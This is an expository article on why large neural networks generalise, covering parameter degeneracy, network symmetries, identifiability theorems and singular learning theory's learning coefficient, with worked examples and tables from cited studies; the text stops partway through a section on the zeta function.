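# Degeneracy in neural network parameters and its link to generalisation

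## Why is it a puzzle that large neural networks generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Different parameter settings often produce exactly the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. Researchers call this degeneracy. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of Sumio Watanabe's work, measures degeneracy with a number called the learning coefficient. Much of the interest in degeneracy comes from a proposed explanation of why networks work on examples outside their training data. The proposal is that simple functions have the most parameter settings, so training tends to arrive at them, and that simple functions tend to be right.

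### Parameters, functions and loss

In the simplest design, a neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. We write w for the full list of parameters and f(x, w) for the network's output on input x. The parameter-function map takes each w to the function the network computes with those parameters. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The map matters because training searches among parameters, while users of a network care only about the resulting function.

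The training loss is the average penalty for wrong outputs on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers it by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of examples. The test loss is the same average on examples not used in training. It estimates the population loss, which is the expected penalty over the distribution the examples come from. A network generalises when it does nearly as well on test examples as on training examples. A network that does equally badly on both also fits this definition, so the interesting case is when both losses are low.

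### The random-label experiment

Classical statistics explains generalisation through capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the class has low capacity and there are enough data, with high probability every function in it has a training error close to its true error, so this holds for whichever function the algorithm picks. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, which suggests that their capacity is too high for this explanation.

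Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the explanation directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with random labels that had no relationship to the images. They then trained standard networks with the same optimiser settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training accuracy was above 99% in all of these runs.

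| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also showed by construction that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

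The experiment with random labels also counts against the idea that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If that subset had low capacity, training error and true error would stay close together on any data. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero. The standard methods for preventing overfitting do not explain generalisation on true labels either, since adding both augmentation and weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. These results do not refute the classical guarantees, which require a condition that these networks do not meet and therefore do not apply to them.

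Training must select from an enormous number of parameter settings that fit the training data, and most of the functions these settings compute predict poorly on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, study a case small enough to count the functions. A Boolean function on seven inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 strings of seven bits, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. Suppose the training set fixes the labels of 64 strings. Then 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly, but only one of them labels the other 64 strings correctly. If we allow up to six mistakes on those 64 test strings, a little over 90% accuracy, about 83 million functions qualify, which is fewer than one in 200 billion of the functions that fit.

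A learner that picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data would therefore score at chance on unseen inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on this task, wide enough to express all 2^128 functions. The networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple but poorly when it was very complex.

Some researchers deny that neural networks pose a special puzzle. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave the same way. A degree-150 polynomial with a stronger penalty on higher-order coefficients fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably well. Wilson recommends combining a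 very flexible set of functions with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

This seems right but incomplete. It removes any suspicion that networks break the rules of statistics, but nobody wrote a preference into the networks in the table by hand, as somebody did for the polynomial. Wilson notes that an architecture can induce such a preference by itself, and degeneracy is one candidate explanation of how.

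### Many settings, one function

The smallest useful example has two parameters, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. The settings (2, 3), (6, 1) and (−1, −6) all compute 6x, as does every other pair whose product is 6. These pairs form a hyperbola in the plane of parameters, and moving along it doesn't change the function. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 computes the zero function, and these pairs form two straight lines that cross at the origin. The crossing gives the zero function somewhat more room in parameter space than nearby functions have.

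Singular learning theory treats a network as a statistical model, meaning a family of probability distributions, one for each parameter setting w. For a network with numerical outputs, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) defines the probability density p(y | x, w) of the label y as a bell curve of fixed width centred on the output f(x, w). Its negative logarithm is half the squared error plus a constant, so minimising squared error is the same as maximising the probability of the data. The cross-entropy loss, common in classification, is also a negative log-probability.

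The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the network's distribution is from the true one, q(y | x). It is the average of log[q(y | x) / p(y | x, w)] over data from the true distribution, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. As a function of w it differs from the population loss only by a constant. Suppose that in the two-parameter example the truth is y = c·x plus noise of variance one. The divergence is then

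K(a, b) = ½ (ab − c)² · E[x²],

where E[x²] is the average of x² over the inputs. It vanishes on the whole curve ab = c.

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameters that doesn't depend on the data. The distribution used to initialise the network randomly can serve as the prior. The posterior comes from multiplying each parameter setting's prior probability by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. A function's prior probability is the total prior probability of all the parameter settings that compute it. This total is the function's parameter volume.

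In the Boolean example, a function that gets any training label wrong has posterior probability zero, and the functions that fit every label keep their relative prior probabilities. If one of these fitting functions has a thousand times the parameter volume of another before the data arrive, it is a thousand times as probable afterwards.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter setting. The (i, j) entry of this matrix is the average product of the derivatives of log p(y | x, w) with respect to the i-th and j-th parameters. Positive definite means, roughly, that a small step in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

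The model a·b·x fails both. Its Fisher matrix is E[x²] times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), whose determinant b²a² − (ab)² is zero everywhere. Murfet and colleagues show that feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) on input z, are also singular, with a degenerate Fisher matrix at every nontrivial weight setting. The standard large-sample formulas of statistics assume that the loss around the best parameter is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. In a singular model the lowest points can form curves and surfaces that cross one another, so Watanabe's theory replaces those formulas.

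### The argument in three claims

With these terms in place, the proposed explanation of generalisation comes apart into three claims.

1. Simple functions have more implementations: they take up more parameter volume than complex functions do.
2. Training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their parameter volume.
3. The functions that people want networks to learn are simple.

The explanation depends on all three assumptions. If complex functions had larger volumes, choosing by volume would favour the wrong solutions. If gradient descent ignored volume, we could learn nothing about trained networks by counting implementations. And if the target functions were complex, a preference for simple ones would make generalisation worse.

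The claim that simple functions have more implementations concerns the architecture and the prior, and researchers can check it by sampling parameters at random and recording which functions result. The claim that training selects by volume is true by construction for Bayesian learning with zero training error, as the Boolean case shows. Gradient descent is a different procedure, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it "a central open question" whether the Bayesian geometry also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

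The simplicity of a function is usually measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. This can't be computed exactly, so experiments use stand-ins such as compressed length. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length depends on the choice of language, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They add that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the low capacity of a whole class of functions, and that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle. Their objection means that the three-part argument must use "simple" in the same sense throughout and that it depends on a fact about data, but it does not show that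 the argument is wrong.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) discuss in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...*, states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible binary classification problems. A learner that does better than chance on simple targets therefore does worse than chance on others. Theorems about networks cannot show which targets a learner will encounter, so this has to be established from evidence about the world.

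Goldblum and colleagues offer some evidence of this sort. Writing down n labels from C classes directly takes n·log₂C bits. One can instead store a compressed copy of a trained network, plus the extra bits needed to recover the true labels from its predictions. For CIFAR-10, the similar collection CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the second method took fewer bits, even counting the decompression code. Random labels almost never allow this. The probability of saving k bits on a uniformly random string is at most 2^(1−k), and a network that had memorised random labels would take up about as much space as the labels themselves. So these labellings are not typical of the set that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over.

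It is less clear how much this explains. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the Boolean study, suggests reasoning in the other direction, from networks' success on a dataset to the conclusion that the dataset cannot be too complex. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that success may well be evidence that the world is simple, but that the simplicity was supposed to explain the success. They also raise the possibility that the patterns come partly from how people collect and label data.

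Their survey cites work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but is inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This is compatible with the compression results on tables, since beating random guessing is much easier than having the best bias for the task. The claim about data is probably safest if the kind of data is specified, and it is fairly well supported for natural images.

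## How many parameter settings compute the same function?

Every network architecture has some redundancy that applies to nearly all the functions it can compute, and some functions have further redundancy of their own. Only this further redundancy can give a function an advantage over others. To test whether simple functions have more implementations, we therefore need to count the two kinds separately.

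### Redundancy that comes with the architecture

A hidden unit is one coordinate of a layer between the input and the output. It has incoming weights, a bias and outgoing weights. If we swap all of these between two units in the same layer, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so the function stays the same. A layer of h units therefore has h! equivalent orderings.

Some nonlinear functions add further symmetries. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so if we negate a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the minus signs cancel and the network computes the same function. ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. Permutations and sign flips are discrete symmetries, which produce a finite number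 of equivalent parameter settings. Rescaling is a continuous symmetry because c can be any positive number, so the equivalent settings form a curve in parameter space.

The table lists some of the symmetries that *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects for common network components. Here g is any invertible matrix of the right size.

| Component | Change that preserves the function | Type |
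|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with the same nonlinearity in every unit | Reorder the units | Discrete |
| tanh unit | Negate all incoming and outgoing weights and the bias | Discrete |
| ReLU unit | Multiply incoming weights and bias by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | Continuous |
| Two linear layers in a row | Multiply the first weight matrix by g and the second by the inverse of g | Continuous |
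| Batch normalisation (standardises each unit's input over a batch) | Multiply incoming weights by c > 0 | Continuous |
| Attention (in transformers) | Multiply the query matrix by the inverse of g and the key matrix by the transpose of g | Continuous |

Continuous families of parameter settings that compute the same function can be large. Attention uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix g and its inverse between them leaves the function unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 coordinates, g has 64² = 4,096 free entries for each attention head.

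### The exact count for tanh networks

The cleanest theorem concerns tanh networks with one hidden layer. With one input and one output, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h),

which has 3h + 1 parameters. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, calls a parameter setting reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

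- some unit has outgoing weight a = 0
- some unit has incoming weight b = 0, so its output is constant
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Any other setting is irreducible. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a setting is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function. He also proved that two irreducible settings compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. There are h! permutations and 2^h combinations of sign flips, and in an irreducible network each pairing of the two gives a different setting, so exactly 2^h · h! settings compute the function. That is 8 × 6 = 48 settings for h = 3 and about 3.7 billion for h = 10.

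The proof depends on linear independence. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, the difference between their formulas, which is a sum of tanh terms and a constant, is zero for every x. When no tanh term is constant and no two match, even after a sign flip, such a sum can be zero for every x only if every coefficient is zero. Each unit in one network must therefore have a partner in the other with the same weights up to sign.

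*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) extends the result to networks with several inputs and outputs. In *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, Kůrková and Kainen (1994) characterised equivalent parameter settings for networks with one hidden layer and a fairly general nonlinearity. For deep tanh networks, Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* that two networks with the same output differ only by permutations and sign flips, provided that both meet certain conditions, such as having no zero biases and no two biases in a layer with the same absolute value. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) identifies a set of deep tanh networks whose outputs determine their parameters up to the same symmetries. The parameter settings outside this set have zero volume.

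### What a spare unit can do

For reducible settings the count becomes infinite. Take a function that needs only two tanh units,

g(x) = δ + α₁ tanh(β₁x + γ₁) + α₂ tanh(β₂x + γ₂),

and implement it in a network with three units and ten parameters. Suppose that units 1 and 2 do the work. Farrugia-Roberts, building on earlier work by Fukumizu and Amari, finds essentially three possibilities for unit 3:

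- It can be unused. If a₃ = 0, then b₃ and c₃ can take any values, which gives two free directions.
- It can be constant. If b₃ = 0, the unit contributes a₃ tanh(c₃) on every input, and the output bias can absorb this by taking the value d = δ − a₃ tanh(c₃). Now a₃ and c₃ are free, which again gives two directions.
- It can duplicate another unit. If (b₃, c₃) = (β₁, γ₁), the two copies share the outgoing weight, so that a₁ + a₃ = α₁. This gives one free direction.

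Any of the three units can be the spare one, and the signs can vary as before. These combinations give 24 planes, 24 curved surfaces and 48 lines of parameter settings, whereas an irreducible three-unit function is computed at 48 isolated points.

These pieces are connected by paths along which the function never changes. For example, if unit 3 is unused, we can move its incoming weight and bias until they match those of unit 1, then gradually transfer the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3, leaving unit 1 unused. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments like this joins any two parameter settings that compute the same reducible function. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven segments are enough.

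Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found the same structure in networks without biases whose nonlinearities lack the sign symmetry. In these networks, a two-unit function in a three-unit network has 12 flat pieces, all connected, and a three-unit function in a four-unit network has 60. They also considered deeper networks that are just large enough to reach zero loss and whose only zero-loss points are isolated permutations of one another. Adding one unit to each hidden layer joins these points into one connected set.

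Reducible settings may matter in practice even though they have zero volume, so a random initialisation from a continuous distribution will never produce one exactly. Farrugia-Roberts gives two reasons: training does not choose parameters at random, and settings near a reducible one have almost the same free directions when the loss is smooth. The second reason seems clearly right, and it is enough for an argument about volume, because a neighbourhood of a reducible setting has positive volume. Farrugia-Roberts leaves open the empirical question of how often trained networks come close to reducible settings.

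### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, rescaling gives every function infinitely many parameter settings, so counting settings doesn't distinguish one function from another. Researchers count dimensions instead. They take a finite set of inputs and form a matrix from the derivatives of the network's outputs on those inputs with respect to each parameter. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways a small change in the parameters can alter those outputs. The functional dimension of a parameter setting is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can give.

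The function q·ReLU(wx) with positive w has two parameters but functional dimension one, because it depends on them only through the product qw. More generally, each hidden unit in a ReLU network has one direction of rescaling that leaves the function unchanged, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. These directions also make the network's Fisher information matrix degenerate.

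Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term hidden symmetry for any redundancy beyond permutation and rescaling. They describe four ways in which it can arise:

- A unit is inactive on every input and stays inactive when its parameters change slightly.
- Two units in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
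- A later layer outputs zero over a region of inputs where earlier layers had built up detail, which erases the effect of the parameters behind that detail.
- The outputs of a layer all lie in a lower-dimensional plane, so the weights of the next layer can change in directions that the plane does not reach.

Unlike a tanh unit, a ReLU unit can be permanently inactive. From the second hidden layer on, a unit receives only non-negative inputs, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it never activates, and small changes to them have no effect. With an initialisation symmetric about zero, a unit with n inputs starts in this state with probability 2^−(n+1), which is 1 in 64 for n = 5 and 1 in 65,536 for n = 15. These redundant settings therefore have positive volume in deep ReLU networks, and random initialisation sometimes produces them.

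To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several architectures and estimated the functional dimension at each initialisation. The table gives the share that reached the maximum. Width is the size of the input and every hidden layer, and depth includes the output layer.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
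| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth makes hidden symmetries much more common. When the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers grew, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly, so the improvement with width in the table depends on the input growing too. The method can only undercount independent directions, so the true shares could be somewhat higher, although changing the number of sample inputs did not alter the conclusions.

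These networks were untrained. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that parameter settings with low functional dimension compute simpler functions that are more likely to generalise, but they leave the question of how functional dimension behaves during training to future work.

### When the function determines the parameters

A ReLU parameter setting is identifiable if the function it computes determines it up to permutation and rescaling. Until recently, theorems guaranteed identifiable settings only for architectures with restricted widths, such as those whose layers never get wider. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, every parameter setting in some open set is identifiable. It follows that the maximum functional dimension of such an architecture equals the number of parameters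 minus the number of hidden units.

The word "most" in the title refers to architectures. An open set has positive volume, but that volume can be tiny, which is consistent with random depth-6 networks nearly always falling short of the maximum.

Grillo and Montúfar also prove that ReLU networks can have extra continuous redundancy even when no smaller network of the same depth could compute the function, and that this happens on an open set of parameter settings. Counting spare units therefore accounts for only part of the redundancy in a deep ReLU network. In a one-hidden-layer tanh network, by contrast, extra redundancy always means that the network could do without a unit.

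For a single hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, classifies every case. On a dense set of settings, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting we choose, permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries. The exceptions include the familiar unused, constant and duplicated units, plus one class that comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives the example

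ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6,

which is the same function as

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

All three units have reversed direction. By the identity, each reversal changes the function by a linear term. Here the three terms add up to the constant −4, which the output bias absorbs.

This example also contradicts a lemma of Grigsby and colleagues, because it has a hidden symmetry despite meeting the conditions under which the lemma ruled them out. Ramakrishnan concludes that those conditions can at best show that a setting is identifiable among its near neighbours. The measurements of functional dimension do not depend on the lemma, since they concern small changes of parameters. But a setting with full functional dimension may still have equivalent settings far away.

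Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe all equivalent settings for networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck in their widths, provided that the parameters are generic (free of coincidences such as exact cancellations). A first-layer unit bends the function along a line or plane in the input space. If every second-layer unit is inactive there, the bend does not appear in the output, and the first-layer unit's parameters can sometimes change without changing the function. This description gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function. The paper also gives deeper examples in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable separately but the whole network is not, so checking a network layer by layer can miss redundancy. No comparable classification exists for general deep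 networks.

### Agreement on the data only

The theorems so far require two networks to give the same output on every possible input. Training loss depends only on the training examples, and far more parameter settings give the same outputs on those. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) study this larger redundancy in trained networks. A flat ocean is a convex region of parameter space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) in which the outputs on a given dataset are constant or nearly constant.

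Their main network classifies images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and 10 outputs, with about 67,000 parameters. They trained it on 60,000 images and analysed its outputs on 10,000 of them. Keeping all ten outputs fixed on 10,000 images imposes 100,000 equations, so a simple count of equations and unknowns would suggest no freedom to change the parameters.

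Lanzillotta and Hofmann found a great deal of freedom in the parameters of trained networks. They first hold the slope of every unit's response to each image fixed and find the parameter changes that don't affect the outputs. They then measure how far the real network can move in these directions before its outputs on the dataset change noticeably. In the second and third hidden layers of networks trained on MNIST, between 16% and 64% of the dimensions of a layer's parameter space were free in this sense once training accuracy was high. Most of the freedom in the second layer came from units that respond to few images. A ReLU unit's incoming weights matter only for the images that activate it, so these units leave many directions unconstrained. In an example with 64 units per layer, the median distance the network could move in the free directions was about 300 times the distance in generic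 ones.

The result depends partly on the nonlinearity. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they found no exactly free directions of this kind, but they could extract a similarly large set of approximately free ones.

Two parameter settings in the same flat ocean give the same answers on the images that define it but may disagree on others. The ocean is therefore a degeneracy of the loss on that dataset, and does not show that many settings compute the same function. We also cannot predict from its size alone how well the network will do on new images, so linking flatness to test error needs separate evidence.

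### Why shared symmetry favours no function

Redundancy that nearly all functions share does not affect which of them has the larger parameter volume. Suppose the three-unit tanh network has a prior that treats all hidden units alike and is symmetric about zero, as standard random initialisations are. Every irreducible function then has 48 settings, all with the same prior density. When we compare the parameter volumes of small neighbourhoods of two such functions, the factor of 48 cancels.

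Rescaling in ReLU networks works in nearly the same way. For every function that uses all the network's hidden units, it adds one dimension per hidden unit to the set of parameter settings that compute that function. The prior can still put more probability on some of these sets than on others. A bell-shaped prior, for instance, favours functions that small weights can produce. This preference comes from the prior's shape, since the number of redundant dimensions is the same for all of these functions.

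Spare units are different, because only some functions leave units spare. Their effect shows up in the volume of settings whose output stays within a small tolerance t of a target function over a bounded range of inputs. If the function needs all three tanh units, all ten parameters must stay within roughly t of one of the 48 exact settings, so the volume is proportional to t¹⁰. If the function needs only two units, the seven parameters that compute it and the spare unit's outgoing weight must be accurate, but the spare unit's incoming weight and bias can take any values. The volume is therefore at least proportional to t⁸. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

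| Units the function needs | Free dimensions | Volume at tolerance t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | proportional to t¹⁰ |
| 2 | 2 | at least of order t⁸ |
| 1 | 4 | at least of order t⁶ |
| 0 (a constant function) | 6 | at least of order t⁴ |

At t = 0.01, each spare unit multiplies the volume by about 10,000, ignoring constants that depend on the function and the prior. This factor grows without limit as t shrinks, so no fixed number of discrete copies can compensate for it. The volumes can be slightly larger than these powers of t because the surfaces of equivalent settings cross. The learning coefficient includes this effect.

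This is the strongest support from counting alone for the claim that simple functions have more implementations. "Simple" here means only that the function needs few hidden units in this particular architecture. A function that needs few tanh units may need many ReLU units, and the minimal ReLU networks with extra redundancy show that the number of implementations does not depend only on the number of units. Whether the functions with large volumes also have short descriptions is a separate question.

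### How much shared symmetry reduces capacity

Shared symmetry could still help to explain generalisation in another way. If many parameter settings compute the same function, a network can express fewer distinct functions than its number of parameters suggests, and its capacity might be low enough for the classical guarantees to apply. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) work out how large this effect is in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*.

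Deng and colleagues measure capacity with the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within distance t of one of them. For a network with S parameters of bounded size, placing a fine grid over parameter space gives a bound of order (1/t)^S. They show that removing the rescaling symmetry lowers the exponent from S to S − H, where H is the number of hidden units (or channels, in a convolutional network). Removing permutations divides the bound by G, the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers. Shen had earlier obtained the division by G but left the exponent at S.

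These savings are very small for the one-hidden-layer network in the random-label experiment. The network had 1,209,866 parameters and 512 hidden units, so the exponent falls to 1,209,354. G is 512!, which has over a thousand digits, but capacity guarantees depend on the logarithm of the covering number. At t = 0.01, ignoring constants, the natural logarithm of the bound falls from about 5.572 million to about 5.567 million, a drop of less than 0.1%.

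The exponent cannot be lowered further, because Deng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order t^(−(S−H)) for any fixed architecture whose hidden layers have width at least two. The division by G is also the best possible for networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper architectures in which almost all settings are identifiable. They also prove that permutation and rescaling are the only function-preserving maps of the whole parameter space within a broad class of smooth maps. Even after the copies these symmetries produce are removed, the class of functions remains far too large for its capacity to explain generalisation. If degeneracy does explain generalisation, it must do so because parameter space is divided unevenly among those functions.

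## How does the learning coefficient measure degeneracy?

In the three-unit tanh network, the volume of parameter settings whose output was within a tolerance t of a given function shrank roughly as t¹⁰, t⁸, t⁶ or t⁴, depending on how many units the function needed. The learning coefficient is a similar exponent, but with the tolerance measured on the loss instead of the output. It applies to any model whose loss is smooth enough, including models whose flat directions can't be listed by hand.

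### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and let B be a small ball around w* in which no parameter setting has a lower loss than w*. For a tolerance ε, the low-loss region is the set of w in B with L(w) − L(w*) < ε, and V(ε) is its volume.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near w* is a bowl. Each of the d coordinates can then move a distance proportional to √ε before the loss rises by ε, so V(ε) is approximately c·ε^(d/2), where the constant c depends on how steep the bowl is. Watanabe found the law that replaces this one in singular models:

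V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Murfet and colleagues note that λ is at most d/2 in a singular model that can represent the true distribution exactly. At small tolerances, a solution with a lower λ has more volume, and if two solutions have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more.

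*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) interprets λ as an amount of information. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes −log₂ f bits, where f is the fraction of the ball that the region fills. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the region's volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying it takes λ more bits. For example, each halving of ε adds five bits for a solution with λ = 5 and two bits for one with λ = 2.

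The tanh volumes fit this description. The loss there is a squared error, so a tolerance of t on the output corresponds to a tolerance ε of about t² on the loss, and a volume that scales as t¹⁰ scales as ε⁵. A function that needs all three units therefore has λ = 5, which is half the number of parameters. Functions that need only two, one or none of the units have λ of at most 4, 3 and 2 respectively.

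### Why counting flat directions is not enough

Sometimes the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss. This happens when, in suitable coordinates near every solution, the loss is a sum of d′ squares with positive coefficients and does not depend on the other d − d′ coordinates. Murfet and colleagues call this case minimally singular, and here λ = d′/2.

Two losses from Lau and colleagues show how this can fail. Restrict both parameters to the square from −1 to 1.

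- For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the low-loss region is where |w₁|·w₂² < √ε. Integrating over the square gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4.

At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the low-loss region of w₁²w₂⁴ has an area of 0.76, nearly a fifth of the square.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes. At a point on the horizontal axis away from the origin, the loss is flat along w₁ but not along w₂, so counting the directions that are not flat would give λ = 1/2. But the loss rises as w₂⁴ along w₂, which is much slower than w₂² near zero. The parameter w₂ can therefore move a distance of order ε^(1/4) before the loss exceeds ε, which gives the exponent 1/4. The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is also misleading. The Hessian is entirely zero at that point,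 so its rank is zero even though the loss depends on w₂.

The answer does at least lie between these two counts. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ whenever the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point). The proof changes coordinates to split the loss into a quadratic part and a higher-order part in the remaining coordinates. The quadratic part contributes half its rank to λ, and the higher-order part can only add to that.

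For the other side, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, use the general fact that λ is at most half the codimension of the set of minima. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. Together these give

½ · (rank of the Hessian) ≤ λ ≤ ½ · (codimension of the set of minima).

In the minimally singular case, the two bounds are equal. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the bounds are 0 and 1/2, and λ = 1/4.

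### Two small networks on a square

We can compare whole functions using the model f(x) = a·b·x. Let a and b lie between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior over the square. The loss is proportional to the squared error in ab, so a loss tolerance of ε corresponds to a tolerance δ on ab that is proportional to √ε.

For the zero function, the low-loss region is where |ab| < δ. If |a| is below δ, b can take any value, and otherwise |b| must be less than δ/|a|. Integrating over a gives an area of 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)). For the function ½x, the region is a thin band around each branch of the hyperbola ab = 1/2, with a total area of about 4δ·ln 2. Both areas contain a factor δ, which is of order ε^(1/2), so both functions have λ = 1/2. Only the zero function's area has a factor that grows like ln(1/δ), so the zero function has m = 2 while ½x has m = 1. This logarithm comes from the crossing of the lines a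 = 0 and b = 0.

At δ = 0.001, the zero function has about 11 times the area of ½x, and at δ = 0.000001 it has about 21 times the area. This ratio grows without limit as δ shrinks, but very slowly.

Changing the nonlinearity makes a much bigger difference. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to a fixed power. If the unit squares its input, the network computes b·(ax)² = ba²x². When the target is the zero function, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴. This has the same form as the earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. Every other function that the network computes with parameters inside the square has λ = 1/2.

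| Network | Function | Area at δ = 0.001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·b·x | 0 | 0.032 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a·b·x | ½x | 0.0028 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b·a²·x² | 0 | 0.249 | 1/4 | 1 |
| b·a²·x² | ½x² | 0.0017 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the squaring network, the zero function has about 150 times the area of ½x² at δ = 0.001 and about 4,800 times at δ = 0.000001. As δ shrinks, a difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in m or in the constant c, which is why the theory is mainly about λ.

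### The zeta function

For most models we can't compute V(ε) by drawing the region. Watanabe's theory instead defines λ through an integral over all parameter settings,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

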